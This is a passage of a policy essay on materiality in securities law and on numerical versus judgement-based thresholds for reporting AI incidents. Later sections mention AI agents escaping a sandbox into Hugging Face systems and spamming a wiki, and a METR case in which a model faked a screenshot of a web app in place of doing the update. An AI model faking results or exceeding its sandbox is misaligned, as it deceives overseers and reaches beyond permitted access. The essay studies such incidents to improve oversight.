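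- Secrecy protects negotiations. That may affect when a company has to speak, the Court said, but it has no bearing on whether the information is significant to an investor.
- A clear line is easy to follow. The Court agreed, but held that "ease of application alone is not an excuse" for ignoring the purpose of the law. A test that always turns on one fact will include too much or too little.

The last reply is weaker than it looks, because people applying a test that relies on judgement will also include too much or too little whenever they judge badly. The Court had a good argument that a bright line produces mistakes, but it did not try to show that a bright line produces more mistakes than judgement does.

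The Court endorsed balancing an event's probability and its magnitude for the company, instead of applying the bright line. Suppose that a Basic share was worth $30 (an invented figure) without a merger, so a merger at $46 would add $16. If the talks had a 10% chance of success, they were worth 0.10 × $16 = $1.60 a share, which is more than 5% of the price. At a 50% chance, they were worth $8. A lawsuit certain to cost the company 10 cents a share would matter far less than the talks at either probability. Under the company's own test, the talks would have been immaterial until the two sides agreed on a price.

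Judges estimate the probability from evidence such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. They assess the magnitude from the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price. Being bought is the most important event that can happen to a small company, so talks about it can become material early, even though most such talks fail.

The balance has the same form as *p* × *H*, the chance that a report leads to useful action multiplied by the harm averted. But the Court did not set a value above which the product becomes material, so judges still have to decide how much is enough. The Court quoted an official committee's advice that nobody can translate materiality into a numerical formula.

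### Errors kept just under the ceiling

TSC and Basic both concerned mergers, and the 5% rule survived in everyday audits. The SEC turned against the rule because of evidence that companies were using it to mislead. In *The "Numbers Game"*, a speech he gave as the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt (1998) attacked "earnings management", in which companies shape their reported profits to match analysts' forecasts. He mentioned a major company that had missed its forecast by one penny a share and lost more than 6% of its market value in a day.

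According to Levitt, some companies deliberately recorded errors within a set percentage and then called them immaterial. If the errors were too small to matter, he asked, "why do they work so hard to create these errors?" He knew of one Fortune 500 company that left a significant error in place after its auditors reported it, using a ceiling of 6% of earnings as justification.

A hypothetical company has 100 million shares trading at $10 each. Analysts expect a profit of 50 cents a share, or $50 million, but it earns $49 million. By booking $1 million of next year's sales early, it meets the forecast with an error of about 2% of income, well below the 5% ceiling. If missing the forecast by a penny a share would have cut its $1 billion market value by 6%, the error has hidden news that would have lowered that value by $60 million.

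In this example the size of the error is a poor guide to its importance, and managers who know the ceiling also know how much they can get away with misstating. Levitt cited unnamed companies to support his claim and did not estimate how many others did the same. Later studies of managers' materiality decisions have examined that question. Levitt asked the SEC's staff to publish guidance that would require companies to consider more than size.

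### The 1999 bulletin

The SEC staff published that guidance, Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (SAB 99), in August 1999. It opens with a hypothetical company whose errors together overstate its net income by 4%, or two cents a share. Management and the auditor conclude that this is immaterial because no item is off by more than 5%. The staff say they may not assume so, because exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

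They did not abolish the percentage. A company may start from the preliminary assumption that a deviation below 5% is unlikely to be material, but it must then look at all the relevant circumstances. The staff list nine that may well make a small misstatement material:

- The misstatement concerns something the company can measure precisely, or an estimate, and how rough the estimate is.
- It hides a change in earnings or another trend.
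- It hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts.
- It turns a loss into a profit, or a profit into a loss.
- It concerns a part of the business that the company has described as important.
- It affects whether the company complies with regulations.
- It affects whether the company complies with loan agreements or other contracts.
- It increases managers' pay, for example by earning them a bonus.
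- It conceals an unlawful transaction.

In several of these circumstances, a small error matters because it moves a figure across another threshold, such as a forecast, a bonus target, a limit in a loan agreement, or zero. The staff give the example of an inventory correction that makes no material difference to a company's profit but puts the company in default on its loans.

Under the item about precision, whether an error is material depends partly on how exactly the figure could have been measured. A company can add up its unpaid bills almost exactly but can only estimate what a lawsuit will cost. An error that would be trivial in the lawsuit estimate may be material in the bills, because the company had little excuse for making it.

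A 5% test can miss an error that turns a loss into a profit, depending on what the percentage is measured against. Suppose a company has $100 million in revenue and $101 million in costs, so it has lost $1 million. If it overstates its revenue by $3 million, it reports a profit of $2 million. The error is 3% of its true revenue, so it falls below the 5% threshold even though it hides the loss.

Measured against income, the same error would have far exceeded the 5% threshold, because it is 150% of the reported profit. Any error that turns a loss into a profit must be larger than the reported profit, since it has to cover the whole loss and then supply the whole profit. A company that applied the 5% rule to its income would therefore catch every such error without any judgement. The example supports choosing the base carefully, or using several bases, and a detailed numerical rule can do both.

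Intent is harder to quantify. The staff answer Levitt's question by saying that managers' intent does not make a misstatement material but can be strong evidence of materiality, because managers who falsify a figure presumably believe that investors will care about it. Investors would also want to know if every profit figure a company publishes contains a margin of error that management can adjust.

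Deliberate errors may also be unlawful even if they are immaterial. A separate part of American securities law requires companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", meaning the detail that would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs. A company does not have to spend large sums correcting small mistakes, and an SEC chairman said in 1981 that companies should not ordinarily spend thousands of dollars to conserve hundreds. But leaving a known error of any size in place because it improves the profit figure is unlikely to be reasonable. American law therefore sets a lower threshold for errors in a company's books than for errors in what it publishes.

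Lynn Turner, the SEC's chief accountant, said in the SEC's announcement that the bulletin did not break any new ground. That was a fair description of its legal effect, since the staff mostly applied TSC, Basic and FASB's old position to errors in accounts. But auditors lost a shortcut that they and the regulator had both relied on, and Mondaq's article predicted that audits would cost more.

### One error, five percentages

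The staff's views are not binding, so their effect depended on whether judges adopted them. A year later, Judge Katzmann (2000) adopted them for the federal appeals court in New York in *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities Company*.

Citizens Utilities, a communications company, boasted of more than fifty consecutive years of rising revenue and earnings. According to the investors who sued it, Citizens earned about $10.1 million in fees in 1995 for helping to finance a Hungarian telephone business. It did not need the money to meet expectations that year, they said, so it waited to report the fees as income until the first half of 1996. Its net income in the first quarter of 1996 rose 15% from a year earlier, or about $5 million. It booked $6.9 million of the delayed fees, before tax, in that quarter.

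A lower court dismissed the case, relying on a *Wall Street Journal* article that reported that most auditors and companies treated anything below 3 to 10% of earnings as immaterial. The court calculated that a whole year's fees came to only 1.7% of a whole year's revenue, but the investors compared the fees with Citizens' income in the periods in which it reported them.

| Fees | Compared with | Percentage |
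|---|---|---|
| About $22 million, including fees booked late in the year | Revenue, all of 1996 | 1.7% |
| $10.1 million | Income before tax, first half of 1996 | 8% |
| $10.1 million | Income after tax, first half of 1996 | 11.9% |
| $6.9 million | Income before tax, first quarter of 1996 | 11.7% |
| $6.9 million | Income after tax, first quarter of 1996 | 17.7% |

Katzmann held that the fees should be compared with income, since the investors alleged that the fees had no matching expenses. He also held that quarterly figures counted as well as annual ones, and he rejected the lower court's reliance on a single percentage. He wrote that SAB 99 did not have the force of law but was well reasoned and consistent with earlier rulings, so he used it. The fees had allegedly hidden a failure to meet forecasts and kept a well-known trend going, and both are on the staff's list.

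The court decided only that the case could not be dismissed at the outset, not that Citizens had deceived anyone. A judge can dismiss a case this early when a misstatement is so obviously unimportant that reasonable people could not disagree. A misstatement involving a small percentage can still meet that standard. Another court had dismissed a claim about 2% of a company's assets, and Katzmann distinguished that case because the company had openly sold itself as a risky investment.

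The choice of base matters just as much for AI incidents. Only a tiny share of ChatGPT users show signs of a possible mental health crisis, but that share is a great many people.

### Reports of harm from a cold remedy

The case closest to incident reporting is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), because it concerned reports that a product had injured people. Matrixx made about 70% of its sales from Zicam, a cold remedy containing zinc. The Court took the following account from the investors' complaint.

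In 1999 a neurologist called Matrixx's customer service line about a cluster of patients who had lost their sense of smell after using Zicam nasal gel. In 2002 a researcher in Colorado told a Matrixx vice president about earlier studies that linked zinc to loss of smell. By September 2003 one of the researcher's colleagues had seen ten such patients and planned to present the findings at a medical meeting. Matrixx warned the colleague not to use its name or its products' names. The next month two users sued Matrixx.

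Matrixx told investors none of this. It said that Zicam was "poised for growth" and forecast that revenue would rise by more than 50%, a figure it later increased to 80%. In an official filing, it warned that lawsuits over its products could harm the business but did not say that two people had already sued. When news broke in January 2004 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was looking into complaints, Matrixx's shares fell from $13.55 to $11.97, about 12%.

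Matrixx argued that reports of harm are immaterial until they are statistically significant, or too numerous to attribute to chance. According to the transcript of *Matrixx Initiatives v. James Siracusano*, its lawyer opened by saying that all drug companies receive such anecdotal reports almost every day. Millions of people take cold remedies, and some of them would have lost their sense of smell anyway, since colds can cause it. A company that published every complaint would produce the avalanche that the Court had warned about in TSC.

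Suppose a company had to disclose a possible side effect of its drug only when the evidence was statistically significant, which usually means that the probability of seeing at least that many cases by chance is below 5%. Among the drug's users, six people a year would be expected to develop some condition by chance alone, and ten do. If the drug is harmless, the probability of ten or more cases is about 8%, so the company could withhold the information. With an eleventh case, the probability falls to about 4%, and the company would have to disclose it. The eleventh case adds little evidence, but if the drug is harmful, waiting for it means that one more person gets hurt.

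The calculation also requires a reliable figure for how many cases to expect, which may not exist for a rare condition or a product that has just gone on sale.

The Court unanimously refused to make statistical significance the threshold. Doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, it reasoned, so a reasonable investor may too. But the mere existence of reports is not enough, because in many cases investors would not care about them. There must be "something more", which can come from the reports' source, content and context. In Matrixx's case, the reports came from medical researchers, were consistent with earlier studies, and concerned the product on which the company depended. In Basic's terms, even a 10% chance of losing Zicam would have meant an expected loss of 7% of the company's sales.

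As in Ganino, the ruling only allowed the suit to go ahead. In 2009, while the case was pending, the FDA had warned consumers to stop using Zicam's nasal products because they could damage the sense of smell.

One part of the decision does not carry over to AI laws. Investors can sue over a misleading statement, but companies have no general duty to publish every material fact, as Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* also explains. A company can therefore limit what it has to disclose by limiting what it says. Matrixx got into trouble because it talked confidently about growth while it held the reports. Under an incident reporting law, a company must report even if it has never mentioned the subject, so what it has to disclose depends more on how the law defines a reportable event.

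### Would, could and might

Accounting also has official definitions of materiality, and standard-setters have argued over a few verbs in them since 2010. Under FASB's 1980 definition, which is close to the Supreme Court's, an error is material if correcting it *would* probably have changed or influenced the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. In 2010 FASB replaced this definition with one it shared with the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the standards used in most other countries. Under the new wording, information was material if leaving it out or misstating it *could* influence users' decisions.

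Read literally, "could" sets a much lower threshold than "would probably", and it resembles the "might" that the Supreme Court had rejected in TSC. American companies thus had accounting and legal definitions that did not match. In 2015 FASB proposed to remove the conflict by giving up its own definition and describing materiality as a legal concept. Investor groups objected because they feared that companies would disclose less and that lawyers would take over a decision that belonged to accountants. In 2018 FASB dropped the idea and returned to its 1980 wording.

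The IASB revised its definition in the same year but kept a version of "could". Information is now material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it "could reasonably be expected to influence" the decisions of the main users of the accounts. The word "reasonably" excludes remote possibilities. The word "obscuring" addresses the problem of excessive disclosure, since a company that hides an important fact among trivial ones has also failed to disclose it.

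None of these versions contains a number, even though FASB and the IASB reopened the definition long after SAB 99 and could have added one. The choice of verb probably makes little difference to an accountant judging a particular error. "Would probably influence" and "could reasonably be expected to influence" may differ in court, but neither helps the accountant decide what to do about an error of 4%.

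### The cost in predictability

Critics of the qualitative test complain mainly that companies cannot tell in advance what it requires. More than 35 years after TSC, courts, litigants and commentators were still struggling to apply its standard, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment *Securities Law* (2012). Brecher, in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, criticises the Zicam ruling for leaving companies unsure what counts as material. The phrase "something more" does indeed give little guidance to an employee who has received ten complaints and must decide whether to approve a press release.

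The appeals court that decided *Ganino* later issued several rulings that are hard to reconcile. In 2009 it upheld the dismissal of a suit against the bank JPMorgan Chase over the treatment of transactions worth about 0.3% of the bank's assets, and it called 5% a good starting place for the analysis. In February 2011, in *Litwin v. Blackstone*, it revived a suit against Blackstone, an investment firm that had sold shares to the public in 2007. Investors said that the firm should have disclosed trouble at companies its funds had invested in, including a bond insurer exposed to risky mortgages and a chipmaker that had lost an exclusive contract with its largest customer. A lower court had dismissed the case because these investments were below 5% of the assets Blackstone managed. The appeals court disagreed because they belonged to the part of the business that Blackstone presented as its flagship.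 The importance of a business segment is one of the nine circumstances in SAB 99.

Five months later the same court ruled in *Hutchison v. Deutsche Bank* that a company's failure to disclose problems with some of its loans was immaterial as a matter of law. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2011) read that decision as an attempt to reconcile two seemingly inconsistent rulings. In 2015 the court upheld the dismissal of a suit against the Royal Bank of Scotland, this time using SAB 99's factors in the bank's favour. Paul, Weiss' *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Suit on Materiality Grounds* (2015) concluded that companies can still win on materiality before trial.

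These outcomes are less erratic than they look. Blackstone lost its dismissal because of a specific fact about its business, and a careful lawyer who had read SAB 99 might have seen the danger. Appeals courts also see a biased sample of cases, because people rarely pay to litigate obvious questions, and companies and their auditors settle most materiality questions privately. But a lower-court judge who could consult SAB 99 still got Blackstone wrong, and a company has to make the same judgement without knowing which facts a court will later consider decisive.

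## The case for numerical thresholds

The main attraction of a numerical threshold is that a company can easily tell whether it applies and can plan for it years ahead. A company that must report an AI incident within days can't wait for a court to say which facts were decisive, but if the law covers every outage longer than two hours, an engineer can apply it. Regulators who use numerical thresholds give this reason for them. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes of automated cars. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it explains that it wrote a "broad and objective" definition of a crash so that companies would have to make fewer subjective judgements.

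Numerical thresholds also let a company know when it has no duty to report. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) applies NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, to cloud providers, search engines and other digital businesses. The European Commission meant the regulation's criteria to be exhaustive, so a company whose incident meets none of them knows it need not report and can concentrate on the repair.

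Supporters add that numerical thresholds are more consistent across companies, because a cautious legal department and a bold one get the same answer from the same facts. A failure to report is also easier to prove. If the EU's test were 10,000 affected users instead of "serious" harm, the AI Office could determine mainly from OpenAI's logs whether the company had to file a formal report on the RubyGems incident. Ease of proof matters more as penalties grow, and NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day from a company that fails to report. Finally, when all companies report at the same threshold, an authority can compare one year or industry with another.

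### What makes an incident "major" in European finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) uses numerical thresholds. It requires 20 types of financial business, including banks, insurers and investment firms, to report major failures of their computer systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major" in two steps.

To count as major, an incident must first affect critical services, such as systems that support the firm's most important functions or financial services that need a licence. The firm then checks the incident against six thresholds, and it is major if it crosses two of them. A malicious break-in that may lead to data losses is major even if it doesn't cross a second threshold.

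Suppose the EU applied the same rules to AI services. An AI tutor with 3 million users, all in France, stops working for 180,000 of them at 9 a.m. on a school day. It comes back after 100 minutes, and engineers repair the underlying fault by evening. Overtime and refunds cost €60,000. Nobody has broken into the company's systems. The tutor is the company's main product, so the outage affects critical services.

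| Threshold | What crosses it | The tutor's outage |
|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000; more than 30% of the financial firms involved in the service; more than 10% of a normal day's transactions; or any especially important client | Crossed: only 6% of users, but 180,000 people |
| Reputation | Press coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that matters to the business | Crossed once complaints arrive |
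| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a service that supports critical functions | Not crossed: repaired the same day, 100 minutes of downtime |
| Countries | Effects in two or more EU member states | Not crossed |
| Data | Lost, altered, exposed or inaccessible data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements; or a malicious break-in that may lead to data losses | Not crossed |
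| Costs | More than €100,000, already incurred or likely | Not crossed: €60,000 |

When the tutor comes back at 10:40, the outage has crossed only one threshold, so it is not yet major. It becomes major by noon, after dozens of parents have complained. The company could check almost every criterion against its logs, but the one that decides this case, repeated complaints, has no number. In practice, an outage that affects more than 100,000 people will nearly always bring repeated complaints, so for a large service, crossing the first threshold is almost enough to make an outage major.

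Two features of these rules would suit AI companies. First, a firm that cannot count the affected clients must estimate the number from a comparable period, such as the same morning a week earlier, so missing data does not justify a delay. Second, the client threshold combines a percentage with an absolute number. The percentage means that small firms need not report every incident that affects a few hundred people, while the absolute number covers incidents at very large firms, where 5% of clients may be millions of people.

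The bookkeeping company's bad weekend would also be major. The fault lasted more than 24 hours and different clients complained, so the company would know that it had to report before anyone had added up the lost invoices. (DORA also has a rule for adding up small incidents with one cause.)

### The first year of reports

Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), the first annual overview by the EU's three regulators for banking, insurance and financial markets. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives the rate as 0.18 incidents per firm, or one report every five or six years from an average firm. That is a light burden, though large banks presumably file more reports.

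The regulators could sort the incidents by month, industry and the criteria that triggered the reports. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* notes that only 10% of the incidents related to cybersecurity. If each firm had used its own definition of "serious", the reports would have been a poor basis for either result.

Still, A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) says the incidents generally had limited direct impact on clients and transactions, although they were classified as major. The thresholds may be too low, or they may capture incidents before many clients are harmed. The number of reports can't show which explanation is right, because that depends on how often a regulator did something useful with a report, which is *p* in the decision rule.

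The data are also less uniform than the rules. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes reporting practices across the EU as inconsistent, even though every firm works from the same numerical thresholds. A single failure can also produce many reports. A summary on the website nocash.ro attributes part of a spike in reports in February 2025 to an outage of TARGET2, a payment system on which banks across the euro area relied. If a widely used AI model failed, the companies that build on it would similarly file many reports about the same failure.

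### How much money has to be lost

DORA's €100,000 is one of several cut-offs that regulators have chosen for financial loss, and the others work differently.

| Rule | Loss that requires a report | Whose loss counts | Is it enough alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (finance) | More than €100,000 | The firm's own, including compensation it pays | No, the incident must cross a second threshold |
| NIS2 regulation (cloud and other digital services) | More than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower | The firm's own, including compensation it pays | Yes |
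| China's cybersecurity measures | More than 5 million yuan, with higher levels at 20 million and 100 million | Any direct economic loss from the incident | Yes |
| NHTSA's crash order | More than $1,000 | Anyone's damaged property | Yes, for fully automated driving |

Under the accountants' 5% rule, a large company could dismiss a large loss as small for its size. The NIS2 regulation prevents this by setting the threshold at 5% of turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is lower. A cloud provider with a turnover of €4 million must report a loss above €200,000. For one with a turnover of €10 billion, 5% would be €500 million, but the fixed amount applies, so it must report a loss of €1 million. The regulation also covers incidents that could cause such a loss.

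Both EU rules have a serious flaw as models for AI, because they count what an incident costs the company. If the bookkeeping company refuses to compensate its clients, its own costs may be a few thousand euros. If it pays all 40 of them in full, it crosses both thresholds. A company that treats its customers badly therefore has less to report, at least until somebody sues. The provider's own costs are a fair guide when the aim is to keep services running, as it is in these rules, but an AI incident law is mostly about harm to other people.

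China sorts cybersecurity incidents into four levels and requires companies to report the upper three. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) translates the official grading guide, which sets separate thresholds for different kinds of harm. For leaked personal information, the thresholds are 1 million, 10 million and 100 million people. According to PwC's *China's cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026), an incident takes the highest level that any single criterion reaches. So if a company leaks the data of 12 million people and causes losses of 6 million yuan (about $840,000), the leak puts the incident at the second-highest level, although the loss alone would put it one level lower.

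Most companies must report within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour, whatever the incident's level. The level affects what officials do next, because a provincial office must pass the more serious incidents to the national regulator within an hour. Since few companies could estimate their losses in four hours, the measures let a company send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours, according to the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

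NHTSA's $1,000 threshold is the smallest of these figures and the one based on the most experience. An early version of its order, described in NHTSA (2021), required companies to report every crash of a car with a fully automated driving system that caused any injury or property damage. By 2025 NHTSA had reviewed thousands of reports and concluded that those about minor "fender benders" seldom contained anything it could act on. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, therefore set the $1,000 threshold.

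A company must still report a crash below the damage threshold if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something, because NHTSA mainly wanted to exclude cases in which another driver ran into a stationary automated car. Regardless of property damage, a company must report within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year from some 110 companies. Each takes roughly two hours, so the total is about a year's work for ten full-time employees.

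### Harms without a unit

All these regimes count things people already know how to count. AI systems also cause distress, discriminate, and escape their developers' control, and critics of numerical thresholds doubt that anyone can quantify these harms.

Discrimination shows the difficulty. Suppose a recruitment system rejects 300 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants from one group and 200 of 1,000 from another. We can count 100 excess rejections, but nobody can say which 100 of the 300 people the system wronged. The company can find the excess only by comparing groups, so it may never notice the problem if it looks at complaints one at a time.

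Severity scales are meant to solve this problem by ranking different kinds of harm on one set of levels. Gomez and colleagues tested a five-level scale on ten incidents, setting the threshold at Level 4, "severe", for harm that had already occurred. Judged by the scale's numerical descriptions, two of the incidents fell below Level 4 in every category of harm, although regulators had treated both as severe. In one, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other was the pattern of mental health crises among chatbot users. Both reached Level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way of combining those ratings.

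The researchers nonetheless classed both cases as ones to escalate after considering the many small harms together, using their judgement to make up for what the numbers left out. They also acknowledge that scales like this favour easily quantified harms, such as deaths and property damage, over harms that are diffuse or build up slowly.

A scale can serve as a legal threshold only if different people put the same incident at the same level. Gomez and colleagues did not measure whether people do, but they accept that other assessors might have made different calls, and they recommend testing the framework in exercises with several kinds of participants. There is reason to expect disagreement, since Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They also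 point out that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

The usual way to report agreement can flatter a scale. Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 of 100 incidents as severe but pick only four of the same ones. They still agree on 88 incidents, because both dismissed the same 84. Had each picked ten at random, they would have agreed on about 82. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

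(88 − 82) / (100 − 82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. Despite overall agreement of 88%, if one reviewer called a company's incident severe, the other would do the same only 40% of the time.

Supporters of numerical thresholds can reply that a law can count something close to the harm instead of measuring the harm itself, such as the number of users whom a company's own safety systems flag as at risk. This works less well for loss of control. A threshold of 10,000 unauthorised posts would have covered the incident in which OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 posts on the German wiki, but not the more dangerous break-in at Hugging Face.

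Existing reporting regimes handle such cases without a numerical threshold. Under DORA, a malicious break-in is major regardless of its cost. The NIS2 regulation requires a report when an incident leads to the theft of trade secrets. If an AI developer is also a cloud provider, this would probably cover the theft of an unreleased model's weights.

### Guesses, and how to correct them

Critics also say that the figures are arbitrary, and the drafting history of these laws supports them, because the figures changed when the harm itself had not. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Sidhu and colleagues, before the state adopted California's definition, which uses 50. In a draft of the Chinese regulator's grading guide, *网络安全事件分级指南*, an incident reached the top level if it disrupted work and life for 30% of a province's population.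 The final text raised this to 50%.

Any severity threshold separates cases that are almost alike. This is also true of a rule that covers "serious" incidents, but nobody knows where that line falls until a regulator or court decides. With a numerical threshold, people can see the arbitrary choice and argue about it, though companies can also stay just below the line more easily.

Objections to the level of a threshold are more important than objections to its exactness. Gomez and colleagues describe a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. It would fall far below California's thresholds for a catastrophe, 50 casualties and $1 billion, and nothing else in the definition clearly covers it. Numerical thresholds as such did not cause this gap, because they can be set much lower. China's lowest reportable loss is about $700,000, less than a thousandth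 of California's figure. Gomez and colleagues themselves consider DORA a sensible middle course between vague wording and extreme numbers, because it uses several measures and sets a moderate threshold for each.

When a rule uses several criteria, a badly chosen threshold for one of them does less harm. Graded levels allow a short report for a modest incident and an urgent call for a grave one. Both approaches lose some of the simplicity that made numerical thresholds attractive.

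The other remedy is to revise the threshold, as NHTSA did. The agency began by collecting reports of nearly every crash, learned which ones were useless, and raised the threshold. The amended order also runs for only three years, so somebody has to reconsider it. However, each revision makes the new figures harder to compare with the old. NHTSA gave that as one reason for keeping its rule that a crash counts if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

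A count of reports does not give a rate. A company may report twice as many crashes as its rival because its cars drive ten times as far. NHTSA does not collect total mileage through its crash-reporting order and says the program is not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. An AI regulator that wanted to compare developers would need to know how much people use each model as well as how many times it fails.

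A threshold that is too low is also easier to correct than one that is too high. Officials can use the trivial reports that arrive under a low threshold to see where the line should go, but when a threshold is too high, hardly any reports arrive and legislators get little evidence that they should lower it. California's $1 billion threshold therefore won't be corrected in the way that NHTSA's order was.

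## The case for judging each incident by its significance

Lawmakers can set numerical thresholds only for harms they have already thought of. NHTSA settled on $1,000 after reading thousands of reports about cars, a technology with over a century of crashes behind it. Nobody drafting an AI law in 2025 would have thought to set a threshold for the number of posts agents leave on an abandoned wiki. With a new technology, the most important incidents are often ones nobody thought to measure, and lowering the existing thresholds does not help to catch them.

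The amount of harm also depends partly on luck, so an incident that does little harm can still reveal a serious danger. OpenAI's agents reached only a little private data at Hugging Face, but if they had been given a different task, the same weakness in the sandbox might have let them into a hospital's network. A company that judges incidents by their significance can report such a weakness before it leads to serious harm.

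### What would change a regulator's mind

Arnold and Llerena build on this argument by proposing that companies report the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest three grounds for a report: the event was unexpected, it points to advanced abilities in a high-risk field such as biology or hacking, or it shows that safety or security measures failed. They would also require a report whenever someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one, even if no harm follows.

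Any one of these grounds would be enough, whereas California's deception category requires all of its conditions to be met. Suppose a lawyer thinks three conditions each have an independent 60% chance of applying. The chance that all three apply is about 22% (0.6³), while the chance that at least one applies is about 94% (1 − 0.4³).

Arnold and Llerena pair this broad trigger with a light reporting requirement. The state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary, so reporting more events would add little work for companies. The narrow categories in those laws could still determine when companies must make more burdensome disclosures.

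The proposal has the same parts as the "total mix" test from TSC, with the regulator in the investor's place.

| Part of the test | Company accounts | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The reader | A reasonable investor | A reasonable regulator |
| What the reader has to decide | Whether to buy, sell or vote for a deal | Whether to warn others, investigate or change the rules |
| What the reader already knows | Published accounts, news, the share price | Developers' safety reports, test results, earlier incidents |
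| What makes a fact reportable | A substantial likelihood that it would significantly alter the investor's picture of the company | A substantial likelihood that it would significantly alter the regulator's picture of the risk |

Equally harmful incidents can differ in significance because the test depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a widely used safeguard has a serious flaw. A developer then reports an incident that is ten times as likely if the flaw exists as if it doesn't. The odds of a flaw rise from 1:19 to 10:19, or a probability of 34%. Another independent incident of the same kind raises the probability to 84%, and a third to 98%. A fourth adds less than two percentage points, so it can hardly affect what the regulator does, even if it causes more harm than the others.

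The company has to make this judgement on somebody else's behalf. Auditors face the same difficulty, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Comparing Auditors’ and Users’ Materiality Judgments* (2023) describes as the "unenviable task" of predicting what various users will consider important. Accountants can get some evidence from share prices, but companies reporting AI incidents cannot, because no price moves when a regulator reads a report. In SAB 99 the SEC staff accept that past swings in a company's share price may show which disclosures investors care about, though they also quote FASB's view that market reaction is "too blunt an instrument to be depended on".

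An AI developer also can't see most of what the regulator knows, because its rivals report in confidence. It may dismiss an event as routine when the regulator has never seen one like it, or work hard on a report about a kind of event that three competitors have already reported. A regulator could reduce both mistakes by publishing a list of the kinds of event it already understands well.

Arnold and Llerena list details that determine the significance of the Hugging Face breach, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the instructions pushed the agents towards cheating, and how long OpenAI took to notice. A company may need weeks to establish these facts. If it had to weigh them all before deciding whether to report, the proposal to judge incidents by their significance would have the same fault that Arnold and Llerena find in California's law. The duty to report should instead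 depend on facts that staff can recognise on the first day, and the regulator should do the weighing.

### A two-step rule

SAB 99 shows how to combine such facts with a number. An AI rule on the same lines would have two steps:

1. If an incident crosses a numerical threshold, the company must report it.
2. If it does not, the company must check it against a list of factors and report it if any of them is present. A low figure is never an excuse.

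This is stricter than SAB 99, which lets a company conclude that an error above 5% is immaterial. After a very bad year, a company can reasonably argue that its profits were too small to measure the error against. It is hard to think of a similar argument for not reporting ten deaths.

The list might contain five factors:

- The system did something that the developer's tests and risk assessments had not predicted.
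- It showed an ability in a high-risk field beyond what the developer had reported.
- A safeguard failed, whether or not harm followed.
- The system gave its developer, its user or a monitor a false picture of what it had done.
- The incident undermines a decision that somebody has already made, such as the decision to release the model.

The factors of surprise, ability and failed safeguards come from Arnold and Llerena. The factor about false pictures adapts SAB 99's guidance on concealment. The factor about earlier decisions adapts SAB 99's loan agreement example, in which a small error matters because knowing about it would have changed what the bank did.

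Arnold and Llerena describe a small incident that makes a good test case. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported that a model asked to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version of the app. Nobody lost money and no customer saw the result, so the incident falls below any numerical threshold.

The model showed no high-risk ability, since faking a web page is easy, and nothing suggests that it got past a safeguard. Its behaviour was also unsurprising by then, because METR had found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. But the screenshot gave a false picture of the work, so the developer would have to report it. If the developer had also relied on the test score when deciding to release the model, the factor about earlier decisions would apply too.

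Requiring a report seems right the first time a model fakes a test result with a fake screenshot. Developers and regulators use test scores to judge whether a model is safe, and faked results make those scores less reliable. California's law would almost certainly not require the report, because one fake screenshot hardly demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

If models cheat routinely, however, the same factor would still require companies to report the hundredth case, when everybody already knows that models cheat. A regulator therefore needs the power to retire or narrow a factor, which Arnold and Llerena would give it. They would also let companies combine and anonymise reports, and send many of them periodically instead of one at a time.

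A rule that requires a report whenever an incident meets any one factor also produces false alarms. If a trivial incident has a 10% chance of appearing to meet each of the five factors, and the chances are independent, companies will report 41% of trivial incidents (1 − 0.9⁵). A sixth factor would raise this to 47%, so drafters should not add one in response to every new scandal.

### The SEC's rule on cyber incidents

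The closest real trial of a significance test for incidents is an SEC rule that took effect on 18 December 2023. It requires companies with publicly traded shares to disclose "material" cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form American companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. The rule sets no numerical threshold and relies on the reasonable-investor test from TSC.

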